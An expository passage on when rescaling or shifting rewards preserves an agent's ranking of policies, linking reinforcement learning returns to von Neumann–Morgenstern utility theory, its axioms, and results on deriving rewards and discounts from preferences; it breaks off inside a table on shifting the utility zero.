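# Rescaling rewards and adding constants: when an agent's preferences over policies stay the same

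## Rewards, returns and what it means for two reward functions to be equivalent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, receives a number called the reward after each step and learns to act in the way that brings in the most reward overall. The task's designer chooses the rewards, and many different choices lead to the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which behaviour the agent prefers. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't either, provided the task never ends. In a task that can end, the addition may change the best behaviour, because the agent's actions often affect how many rewards it collects before the end. The facts about multiplying and adding both go back to a result about choice under risk by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, that utility has no fixed zero and no fixed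 unit.

### The decision problem

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At every step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state, either of which may be random. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so a state has to contain everything about the past that still affects them.

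Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the model with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot has two states, high battery and low battery. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also return to its charger. Searching can drain a high battery to low or a low battery to empty, and if the battery is empty, somebody has to rescue the robot. The robot receives a reward of +1 for each can and −3 for each rescue. The states, actions, probabilities of moving between states and rewards, together with a starting point and a rule for weighing later rewards against earlier ones, define the problem.

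In this model, the designer's purpose is expressed only through the rewards. Sutton and Barto warn against using them to teach the agent how to achieve that purpose. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces but lose the game. A designer who changes the rewards therefore needs to know which changes also alter the task.

A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, or the probability with which it does each thing. Following a policy produces a trajectory, one complete sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return of a trajectory, G, is the sum of its rewards, with later ones possibly counting for less:

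G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ is the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each further step of delay. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward, and at γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. A reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

A policy can lead to many trajectories because of chance. The policy value, J, is the expected return from the start of the task, which is the average return over all those trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. We can compare any two policies by their J, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher J. Because J depends only on the average, a policy with a certain return of 6 has the same value as a policy with an even chance of 12 or 0.

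Some tasks never end. Sutton and Barto call these continuing tasks, and their examples are the ongoing control of an industrial process and a robot with a long working life. Without discounting, the returns in such a task can be infinite. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step and an agent that receives 2 at every step both have infinite returns, so their returns don't show which did better. With a discount factor γ below 1 and bounded rewards, every return is finite.

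Other tasks fall into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. Each episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, and the next one starts independently of how the last one went. If every episode is sure to end, the undiscounted sum of rewards (γ = 1) is well defined.

The same physical problem can often be treated as either episodic or continuing. In Sutton and Barto's pole-balancing task, a cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole from falling over. The episodic version can give a reward of +1 for each step until the pole falls, so the return is the number of steps survived. The continuing version can give −1 at each fall and zero otherwise, with discounting that shrinks the penalty for later falls. In both versions the agent does best by keeping the pole up as long as possible, though the rewards have opposite signs.

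One formula can cover both kinds of task if we treat ending an episode as entering an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero. Three rewards of +1 followed by the end then become the endless sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, …, which still sums to 3. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines terminal states in the same way. Under this convention, a designer can freely change the rewards during an episode, but the reward after it ends is always zero.

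### Three meanings of "equivalent"

A reward function assigns a reward to everything that can happen in the environment. Two reward functions may assign different numbers and still define the same task, and researchers have used at least three standards for when they do.

Under the loosest standard, two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe this as a classical view and cite 1999 work by Andrew Ng and colleagues, who looked for changes to a reward function that leave the optimal policy unchanged. A stricter standard requires the two functions to rank all policies by value in the same order, with the same ties. The strictest requires them to rank all lotteries over trajectories in the same order by expected return. A lottery is a set of outcomes, here whole trajectories,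 with a probability for each. This standard includes lotteries that no policy could produce in the environment.

If two reward functions rank all lotteries over trajectories alike, they also rank all policies alike, and so they have the same optimal policies. This is because each policy produces one lottery over trajectories in a given environment, and the policy's value is the expected return of that lottery. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) similarly treats preferring one policy to another as preferring, from some time onwards, the distribution of outcomes it produces.

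The implications do not run the other way. Suppose an agent faces three buttons, and pressing any of them ends the episode.

- Old rewards: left 2, middle 1, right 0.
- New rewards: left 2, middle 0, right 1.

Always pressing left is the only optimal policy in both cases, but middle and right have swapped ranks. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) contains a general method with a similar effect, which assigns a reward of 0 to every action that was optimal in its state and −1 to every other action. The optimal policies stay the same. For the buttons, the new rewards are 0, −1 and −1, so the second-best and worst buttons are now tied.

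That loss would do no harm if the agent were certain to find a best policy. Abel and colleagues give the example of a small grid world with a goal square and a fire square, where the natural description of the task is to reach the goal as quickly as possible. That description does not distinguish between an agent that walks straight into the fire and one that stays at the start for ever, though most people would see a large difference. Skalse and colleagues add that learning algorithms often stop short of the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole order of policies.

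Abel and colleagues prove that some rankings of policies do not come from any ordinary reward function, in which the reward depends only on the current step. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives a simple example, the task "always go in the same direction". If always going left and always going right are both optimal, then so is a policy that goes left in one state and right in another, which the task forbids. Changing rewards without changing the task is a narrower problem, since it starts from a ranking that some reward function already produces.

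Two reward functions can rank all policies the same way but rank lotteries over outcomes differently. For example, an agent can toss a fair coin or do nothing, and doing nothing gives a reward of 0. One reward function gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the other gives 0 for heads and 1 for tails. Tossing has an expected reward of one half under both, so they rank every policy alike. They rank "heads for certain" and "tails for certain" in opposite orders, but no policy can produce either of those with a fair coin.

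Such disagreements appear when the environment changes. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) construct a grid with slippery floors, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. They define two reward functions that, averaged over the slips, both give +1 for going right and −1 for going left. When they remove the slipping, going right is better under one reward function and going left is better under the other. Agreement on policies therefore depends on the environment, while agreement on lotteries carries over to any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor.

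Skalse and Abate also show that two reward functions agree on lotteries from a common starting state if and only if the returns of all trajectories from that state satisfy G₂ = aG₁ + b, where a is positive and a and b are the same for every trajectory. This is a positive affine transformation. The condition applies to whole returns, but designers usually change rewards one step at a time. Adding a number to the reward at each step adds the same b to every return only if the added amounts sum to the same total on every trajectory.

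### An agent with four options

A small episodic task without discounting illustrates the difference. Each episode lasts at most 100 steps, and at the start the agent commits to one of four options.

| Option | Steps until the end | Return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quit | 1 | 0 |
| Take exit A | 2 | 4 |
| Take exit B | 6 | 6 |
| Wander until the limit | 100 | 0 |

Only the agent's own choice can be random in this task, so the value of a policy that always takes the same option is that option's return in the table. Exit B is best, exit A comes next, and quitting ties with wandering. The step limit is part of the task, so reaching step 100 ends the episode just as an exit does, and no reward after that counts.

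The agent maximises the total reward for the episode, so it prefers exit B, which gives 6, to exit A, which gives 4, even though exit A gives more per step. The number of steps would affect the ranking only if rewards were discounted. If each exit gave its whole reward on the last step and γ were 0.9, exit A's return would be 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 and exit B's would be 6 × 0.9⁵, or about 3.54, so the agent would narrowly prefer exit A. The discount factor is as much a part of the problem as the rewards are, so a comparison between two reward functions has to hold it fixed.

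The sizes of the returns matter as well as their order. An agent that tosses a coin between quitting and exit B has an expected return of 3, which is worse than the 4 from exit A. If exit A's return were 1 instead, the four trajectories would keep the same order, but the coin toss would now beat exit A. So when policies can randomise, a change in rewards can preserve the order of all trajectories and still alter the ranking of policies. By randomising at the start, the agent can produce any lottery over these four trajectories, so here, unlike in the slippery grid, two reward functions agree on how to rank policies exactly when they agree on how to rank lotteries.

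### Which changes leave the ranking alone?

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study training methods that prepare an agent for mistakes in its reward function by having an adversary search a set of plausible alternatives for the most harmful one. Many of those alternatives rank policies in the same order, so searching among them is wasted effort. Their smallest example has two states and two actions, both of which lead from the first state to the second. Only the difference between the two rewards affects the agent's choice, so adding the same number to both doesn't change that choice. Their method keeps one representative of each family of equivalent reward functions and discards the rest.

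In that illustration both actions use up exactly one step. The four options above use up 1, 2, 6 and 100.

In one exercise, Sutton and Barto describe a grid world that runs forever, with positive rewards for reaching goals and negative rewards for hitting the edge, and ask the reader to prove that only the differences between rewards matter, not their signs. They then ask what happens when a constant is added to every reward in an episodic task, such as running a maze. The earlier proof doesn't hold there. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a constant shift can change the optimal policy when episodes end. Which changes to the rewards preserve the ranking of policies, and why does the answer depend on whether the task can end?

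## Why utility has no fixed zero or unit

In the early twentieth century, economists argued about whether it makes sense to put a number on how much someone wants something. If a person picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the choices apparently reveal only an order. The textbook chapter *Preference* points out that utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and milk fit those choices, but so do 100, 0 and −8. Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" wanted to give up numerical utility altogether. If they were right, maximising expected utility would be meaningless, because the average of arbitrary numbers is also arbitrary.

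In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern compared measuring utility to measuring heat. People could once say only that one body felt warmer than another, not by how much. Thermometers made temperature a number, once someone had chosen a zero and a unit. These choices differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit, so 20 degrees Celsius is "twice" 10 degrees Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A scale whose zero and unit are both arbitrary is called an interval scale. Physicists later found an absolute zero for temperature, but the theory of choice has no equivalent.

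Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more about a person's utilities than choices between guaranteed outcomes do. Von Neumann rediscovered the idea in a simpler form, using lotteries with known probabilities.

### Four conditions on preferences

The theory starts from an agent's preferences between lotteries. An outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery in which it has probability 1. The prize in a lottery can be another lottery, and then only the final probabilities matter. For example, a 50% chance of playing a gamble with an 80% chance of chocolate counts as a 40% chance of chocolate. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result applies to agents whose preferences satisfy four axioms.

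Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent. That is easy to accept for two flavours of ice cream. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives a harder case, which compares two more people in the world learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers think a rational person may have no view about which is better.

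Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Someone whose preferences violate it can lose money without limit. Suppose a person is willing to swap A for B and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, the person trades it for B, trades B for C, and then pays a dollar to get A back. The person can then repeat the same trades.

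Under the continuity axiom, if A is the worst of three options, C the best and B in between, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. In the encyclopedia's example, A is death, B is the status quo and C is a gain of $10. Many people say they would accept no risk of death for $10, but the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. The axiom rules out any outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking.

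Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which one an agent prefers. If an agent prefers chocolate to vanilla, it also prefers "chocolate if a coin lands heads, nothing if tails" to "vanilla if heads, nothing if tails". The same holds for any third option and any probability of heads above zero. If the agent is indifferent between the original two options, it is also indifferent between the mixtures.

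Independence is the most disputed of the four, mainly because of a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, somebody draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
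| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because L2 is certain, and prefer L3 to L4 because both are risky and L3 has the larger prize. No assignment of utilities fits both choices. L1 and L2 give the same prize on tickets 35–100, so those tickets cancel out, and preferring L2 requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0). L3 and L4 also give the same prize as each other on those tickets, and preferring L3 requires the opposite inequality.

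Allais's choices are evidence that the axioms don't describe people accurately, and some philosophers think they also count against independence as a standard of rationality. They matter less for the agents in this report. An agent that ranks lotteries by expected return, with every return finite, satisfies all four axioms because it compares averages.

### Building a utility function from choices

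If the preferences meet the four conditions, we can construct a utility function from them. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) carries out the construction in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step of an argument by computer. The list of possible outcomes is finite, so one of them is at least as good as all the others and one is at least as bad. We give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise.

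Suppose the outcomes are no ice cream, vanilla and chocolate, in increasing order of preference. The agent prefers vanilla for certain to a 30% chance of chocolate and a 70% chance of no ice cream, but prefers vanilla less than the same gamble with a 45% chance of chocolate. Further questions narrow the range until we find that the agent is indifferent at 3/8, or 37.5%. If we set the utility of no ice cream to 0 and chocolate to 1, vanilla has a utility of 3/8.

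This works only if each outcome has exactly one indifference probability. Continuity guarantees at least one. There can't be two, because the agent always prefers a higher chance of the best outcome. *Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015), a set of notes for an MIT economics course, derives this preference from independence. For example, a 40% chance of chocolate is the same as tossing a coin and playing an 80% gamble on heads but getting nothing on tails. An 80% chance is the same as playing the 80% gamble whichever way the coin lands. The two differ only on tails, where the agent gets either the 80% gamble or nothing. It prefers the gamble, so by independence it prefers the 80% chance overall. The same argument works for any two probabilities.

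We still have to show that the agent ranks all lotteries by their expected utility. Take a lottery with a one-half chance of vanilla, a one-quarter chance of chocolate and a one-quarter chance of nothing. The agent is indifferent between vanilla and a 3/8 chance of chocolate, so by independence we can swap one for the other inside the lottery without making it better or worse. The new lottery gives only chocolate or nothing, and the chance of chocolate is 1/2 × 3/8 + 1/4 = 7/16, which is also the expected utility of the original lottery. We can reduce every lottery to a chance of the best outcome in this way, and that chance always equals the lottery's expected utility. Since the agent prefers higher chances of the best outcome, it prefers higher expected utility.

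The procedure that *Preference* describes can use any two outcomes as reference points, not just the best and worst, as long as the agent prefers one to the other. Suppose we assign a utility of 0 to no ice cream and 1 to vanilla. The agent is indifferent between vanilla and a 3/8 chance of chocolate, so 1 = 3/8 × u(chocolate), and chocolate has a utility of 8/3. The utilities 0, 3/8, 1 and 0, 1, 8/3 describe the same agent. Multiplying the first set by 8 gives 0, 3, 8, which also describes this agent and is easier to use because it has no fractions.

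### Why only the zero and the unit are free

The uniqueness half of the theorem is that every positive affine transformation of a utility function represents the same preferences, and no other function does.

For the first part, let u be a utility function, and define v(x) = au(x) + b for every outcome x, with a greater than zero. Consider a lottery that gives outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, … Its expected utility under v is

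p₁(au₁ + b) + p₂(au₂ + b) + … = a(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …) + b(p₁ + p₂ + …).

The probabilities add up to 1, so the last term is b. The expected utility under v is therefore a times the expected utility under u, plus b. When the agent compares two lotteries, b cancels, so the difference in expected utility under v is a times the difference under u. Because a is positive, both differences have the same sign, and the agent's choice stays the same.

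For the second part, let u and v be any two functions whose expected values both represent the agent's preferences. Take any outcome x, and let p be the probability at which the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. This p comes from the agent's choices alone, so it is the same whichever function we use. Indifference means equal expected utility:

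u(x) = p × u(best) + (1 − p) × u(worst).

Rearranging gives

p = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

The same equation holds with v in place of u. Both right-hand sides equal p, so they equal each other, and solving for v(x) gives v(x) = au(x) + b, where

a = (v(best) − v(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)) and b = v(worst) − a × u(worst).

Neither a nor b depends on x, so the same two numbers convert between u and v for every outcome. Both functions rank the best outcome above the worst, so the numerator and denominator of a are both positive, and so is a. If the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, the fraction is undefined, but then u and v are both constant functions and differ only by a constant.

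The multiplier a must be positive. Multiplying by zero gives every lottery the same expected utility, so the agent has no preferences among them. Multiplying by a negative number reverses every preference. With a = −1, for example, the ice cream utilities 0, 3 and 8 would become 0, −3 and −8, and the agent would try to avoid chocolate.

With a = 2 and b = 4, the utilities 0, 3 and 8 become 4, 10 and 20. The indifference probability for vanilla was (3 − 0)/(8 − 0) = 3/8. It is now (10 − 4)/(20 − 4) = 6/16, which is again 3/8.

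An arithmetic slip in Li's paper shows how little freedom there is in choosing equivalent utilities. Li illustrates the uniqueness theorem with utilities of 1 for a holiday in Paris, 0.7 for Rome and 0 for a remote village. Multiplying these by a = 4 and adding b = 1 gives 5, 3.8 and 1, but the paper lists 3.5 for Rome. With 3.5, an agent would be indifferent between Rome and a 2.5/4 = 62.5% chance of Paris (with the village otherwise), instead of a 70% chance. That agent would give up Rome for a 65% chance of Paris, while the original agent would not. The slip doesn't affect the computer-checked proof.

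### What the numbers can and cannot express

Ordinal utility, the kind Pareto accepted, allows many more transformations. It records only the order of the outcomes, and any increasing transformation preserves that order, including squaring when no utility is negative.

| Outcome | u | 2u + 4 | u² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Vanilla | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Chocolate | 8 | 20 | 64 |
| Indifference probability for vanilla | 3/8 | 3/8 | 9/64 |

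The options have the same order in all three columns. But an agent that maximises the expected value of u² would give up vanilla for a 20% chance of chocolate, because 0.2 × 64 = 12.8 is more than 9. An agent with utility u would refuse, because 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 is less than 3. For a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity are enough for an ordinal utility function to exist. Adding continuity and independence, applied to lotteries, determines the utility function except for its zero and unit.

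Changing the zero and unit preserves the order of the outcomes and the ratios between differences in utility. In the table, the step from vanilla to chocolate is 5/3 the size of the step from nothing to vanilla, both under u (5 to 3) and under 2u + 4 (10 to 6). Arbital's *Utility function*, an online explainer, treats such ratios as all the information in a utility function. An agent's choices can fit a utility function even if the agent doesn't store any numbers.

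A ratio of two utilities, unlike a ratio of two differences, has no such meaning. Chocolate has 2.67 times the utility of vanilla under u and exactly twice the utility under 2u + 4, though the agent's preferences are the same. The sign of a utility is also arbitrary. If we subtract 5 from every utility under u, getting nothing has a utility of −5, vanilla −2 and chocolate 3, but the agent likes vanilla no less than before. To say that an outcome is good or bad in itself, rather than better or worse than another, we would need a zero defined by something other than the agent's preferences.

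Comparisons between agents fail for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who rank a holiday in Amsterdam worst, Bangkok second and Cardiff best. Both are indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, so utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 represent the preferences of each. They would make the same choices even if the holidays ranged from living hell to a dream come true for one of them, and from bad to quite bad for the other. So we can't add up two people's utilities, or say which of them gains more, without further assumptions.

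The freedom to rescale applies to utility, not to the outcomes themselves, such as amounts of money. Arbital's example is a choice between $1,000,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,000,010 or nothing. The gamble's expected payment is $5 higher, but most people would take the certain million. Utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2 for $0, $1,000,000 and $2,000,010 represent that preference, with any aversion to risk already included, because they give the gamble an expected utility of 0.6 and the certain million a utility of 1.

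Economists have long disputed whether utility differences also measure how strongly a person feels. *A note on uncertainty and perception concerning measurable utility* (Qin and Shubik, 2015) describes how Lloyd Shapley in 1975 derived utility from direct comparisons of intensity instead of lotteries, such as whether the step from A to B is bigger than the step from C to D. His function is also unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so it has no natural zero either. Qin and Shubik give conditions under which intensity comparisons and lotteries yield the same function, though they suspect that real people don't meet those conditions.

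### From the 1944 book to Herstein and Milnor

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book does not state independence explicitly, but *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) explains where the book assumes it implicitly. The book treats a utility as shared by a whole class of lotteries between which the agent is indifferent, then mixes these classes according to probabilities. That makes sense only if replacing a lottery in a mixture with any other from its class leaves the mixture equally good, which is one form of independence.

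Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared mixing with physical operations such as combining two masses. Combining masses depends on a similar fact, that replacing an object with another of equal mass doesn't change the total. Fishburn and Wakker observe that experiments have confirmed this for masses, but research on risk has found many violations of the corresponding condition for lotteries. Norman Dalkey noticed the hidden assumption in 1949, but few people read his paper. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of independence in 1950, and Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion about the book in 1952.

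Israel Herstein and John Milnor simplified the theory in 1953, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Measurable Utility*. They replaced lotteries with mixture sets, whose elements can be any things that can be mixed in proportions, subject to a few rules. They stated continuity in terms of the mixing proportions, so they didn't need to define how close two lotteries are. They also assumed independence only for half-and-half mixtures: if the agent is indifferent between x and z, it is indifferent between an equal mixture of x and y and an equal mixture of z and y. Denti notes that the theorem is much harder to prove from this weaker assumption. Qin and Shubik report that the resulting utility function is still unique up to a positive affine transformation. Its zero and unit are therefore arbitrary under these axioms too, as they are under von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

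If an agent's preferences are incomplete, meaning it can't compare some options, no single utility function can represent them, because a single function ranks every option. Economists instead use a set of functions and count one option as at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) shows that such a set can exist only if the preferences satisfy Herstein and Milnor's continuity condition, and that in very large mixture spaces this condition is not always enough. Each function in the set still has an arbitrary zero and unit, because multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change how it ranks the options.

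### The outcome that stayed at zero

The proof that adding b is harmless relies on adding it to every possible outcome. A puzzle on the forum LessWrong, *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* (Liron, 2016), shows how easy it is to overlook one. It starts with a utility of 3 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate. A 50% chance of chocolate is then worth 4, so the agent prefers it to certain vanilla. Adding 4 makes vanilla 7 and chocolate 12. The 50% chance now seems to be worth 6, less than 7, so the agent appears to switch to vanilla, even though adding a constant should never change a preference.

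Several readers found the mistake. The gamble has a 50% chance of chocolate and a 50% chance of nothing, but Liron left "nothing" at 0 while adding 4 to the other two outcomes. If 4 is added to "nothing" as well, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 8, which is more than 7, so the agent still prefers the gamble.

The faulty numbers describe a different agent. Subtracting 4 from 0, 7 and 12 gives −4, 3 and 8, so the calculation in effect makes getting nothing worse by 4 and leaves the ice creams unchanged. The indifference probability for vanilla rises from 3/8 to 7/12, or about 58%, so the agent no longer prefers a 50% chance of chocolate to vanilla. If we add b to the two ice creams but not to "nothing", the indifference probability becomes (3 + b)/(8 + b). This equals one half at b = 2, where the agent's preference between vanilla and the 50% gamble flips. It reaches 95% at b = 92,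 and with a large enough b the agent refuses almost any risk of getting nothing.

Forgetting the outcome "nothing", which has utility 0, causes errors when we add a constant to the utilities but not when we multiply them. If we double the utilities of vanilla and chocolate and forget "nothing", we still get the right answer because twice 0 is 0, so multiplication would not have exposed the mistake.

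The same asymmetry causes the trouble with episodic tasks. When a designer adds a constant to the reward at every step of an episode, the reward after the episode ends stays at zero, much as the utility of a person's death may stay at zero while the utility of every other outcome shifts.

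## How utilities of whole trajectories become rewards per step

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about a choice between lotteries, but a reinforcement learning agent makes many choices and receives a reward after each one. We can connect the two by treating a whole trajectory as a single outcome and its return as that outcome's utility. A policy is then a lottery over trajectories, and its value J is the expected utility of that lottery.

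Suppose we replace every return G with aG + b, where a is positive and both numbers are the same for every trajectory. By the same calculation as for the ice creams, every J becomes aJ + b, so the policies keep their order. In the task with four options, the returns were 0 for quitting, 4 for exit A, 6 for exit B and 0 for wandering. With a = 2 and b = 3, these become 3, 11, 15 and 3. The value of a coin toss between quitting and exit B rises from 3 to 9, which is still less than the 11 for exit A.

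We add b once to each trajectory's return, however long the trajectory is. Adding 3 to the reward at every step instead raises the return by 3 for quitting, which takes one step, and by 300 for wandering, which takes a hundred. The theorem covers adding the same constant to every trajectory's return, so it doesn't apply to this change. To find out which changes to the rewards shift every return equally, we need to know how a trajectory's utility splits into rewards.

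### Splitting a utility into rewards

The utility of a trajectory can always be split into rewards per step. Michael Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that we can define the reward for a step as the utility of the trajectory with that step minus its utility without it. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole trajectory, and defining them this way requires only the four axioms. But such a reward can depend on everything that happened before, not just on the current step. If an agent wants one scoop of each flavour, the reward for a scoop of chocolate depends on whether it has already had chocolate.

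*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) adds a fifth axiom, called memorylessness. Under this axiom, for any trajectory and any two lotteries L and M over what happens from its final state onwards, the agent prefers the trajectory followed by L to the trajectory followed by M exactly when it prefers L to M. The past can still make the agent better or worse off, but it can't change which future the agent prefers.

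The agent that wants one scoop of each flavour violates this axiom. So does the task "always go in the same direction", which no ordinary reward function can express. In that task, whether the agent prefers to go left or right depends on which way it has already gone. Bowling and colleagues trace a similar counterexample from Abel and colleagues to the same kind of violation. A designer can often fix the problem by including the relevant history in the state, such as which flavours the agent has eaten.

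With memorylessness in place, the uniqueness theorem does the rest. Let t be a single transition, meaning a state, an action and the next state, and let τ be a trajectory that follows it. Consider two ways of assigning utilities to the possible futures after t. One gives each future τ its own utility, u(τ). The other gives it the utility of t and τ together, u(tτ). Memorylessness means that both represent the same preferences over lotteries, and any two utility functions that do so differ only by a positive affine transformation. There must therefore be a number r(t) and a positive number m(t) such that, for every τ,

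u(tτ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ).

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh set the utility of the empty trajectory to zero. The formula then gives u(t) = r(t) when nothing follows the transition t, so r(t) is the utility of that transition on its own. In the affine transformation, the additive constant is the reward and the scale factor is the discount.

Suppose an agent may have to queue before it gets ice cream. The utilities of nothing, vanilla and chocolate are 0, 3 and 8, and queuing has a reward of −2 and a multiplier of 0.9.

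| What follows | Utility without the queue | Utility with the queue first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | −2 |
| Vanilla | 3 | 0.7 |
| Chocolate | 8 | 5.2 |

The agent dislikes queuing, but queuing doesn't change its preferences between flavours. Without the queue, it was indifferent between vanilla and a 3/8 chance of chocolate. With the queue first, the indifference probability is (0.7 + 2)/(5.2 + 2) = 2.7/7.2, which is also 3/8.

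Applying the formula repeatedly gives the utility of a longer trajectory. For three transitions it is

r₁ + m₁r₂ + m₁m₂r₃.

If every multiplier equals the same number γ, this becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃, the ordinary discounted return. The discounting follows from the same theorem as the reward, whereas in reinforcement learning it is usually a separate assumption about how much the future matters.

### When the discount is the same at every step

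With memorylessness alone, each transition can have its own multiplier, and some multipliers can be greater than 1, which magnifies everything after those transitions. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a decision problem with such rewards and multipliers an affine-reward MDP. They show that it still has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, as long as every policy has a well-defined value.

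A plain sum of rewards, with every multiplier equal to 1, requires a stronger axiom, additivity. We can test whether an agent satisfies it by offering the agent a choice between two coin tosses.

- Heads: the queue and then chocolate. Tails: nothing.
- Heads: the queue and then nothing. Tails: chocolate without a queue.

Each gamble contains a 50% chance of queuing and a 50% chance of chocolate, and they differ only in whether the two occur together. An agent whose preferences satisfy additivity is indifferent between the gambles. The agent in the table prefers the second, which has an expected utility of (−2 + 8)/2 = 3, compared with 5.2/2 = 2.6 for the first. With a multiplier of 1, the queue followed by chocolate would have a utility of 6, and both gambles would have an expected utility of 3.

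Bowling and colleagues replace memorylessness and additivity with a single axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which contains the discount explicitly. Let A and B be two possible futures. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between these gambles:

- t and then A with probability 1/(1 + γ), otherwise B;
- t and then B with probability 1/(1 + γ), otherwise A.

Putting t in front of both futures multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ. For the agent in the queue, γ is 0.9, so the probabilities are 10/19 and 9/19. If A is chocolate and B is vanilla, the first gamble is worth (10 × 5.2 + 9 × 3)/19 and the second (10 × 0.7 + 9 × 8)/19. Both equal 79/19, or about 4.16.

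The axiom allows γ to vary between transitions, from 0 to 1. If the same γ satisfies it for every transition, we have the standard discounted return, and if that γ is 1, the axiom is equivalent to additivity. Bowling and colleagues also prove that the axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ can be any positive number. They state this result for γ ≥ 0, but their proof assumes γ > 0. The equivalence needs that assumption because a transition with γ = 0 makes the agent indifferent between all futures after it, even ones it otherwise has a preference between.

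An algorithm can recover the rewards and discounts from an agent's preferences. It finds the discount for a transition by dividing the utility of doing it twice by the utility of doing it once, then subtracting 1. For example, queuing once has a utility of −2, and queuing twice has a utility of −2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −3.8, so the ratio is 1.9 and the discount is 0.9. The method fails for a transition with a reward of zero, because both utilities are then zero and the ratio is undefined.

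Researchers disagree about whether the discount should be constant. Silviu Pitis, whose 2019 work both papers build on, combined the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms with further conditions and derived a discount that depends on the state and action. According to Bowling and colleagues, he argued that a fixed discount can't represent every preference we might consider rational. They agree, and give the example of episodic tasks, where the discount can be constant during the episode and drop to zero on the last transition. They depart from both earlier papers by defining preferences over histories of observations and actions, without assuming that the agent sees a complete state, so their result applies to environments that are not Markov decision processes.

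### Moving the zero

The rewards in Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's theorem are unique up to multiplication by a positive number. Utilities also have an arbitrary zero, but the theorem does not allow adding a constant to the rewards, because setting the empty trajectory's utility to zero by convention removes that choice.

We can undo that choice and see what happens to the rewards. Let v(τ) = u(τ) + b for every trajectory, including the empty one. Then

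v(tτ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ) + b = r(t) + m(t)(v(τ) − b) + b,

and collecting the terms with b gives

v(tτ) = [r(t) + b(1 − m(t))] + m(t)v(τ).

So adding b to every utility increases each reward by b(1 − m) and makes the empty trajectory, which is what remains when the task ends, worth b instead of zero. The table shows both effects for b = 10.

| Multiplier m | Added to each reward | Value of ending |
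|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 10 |
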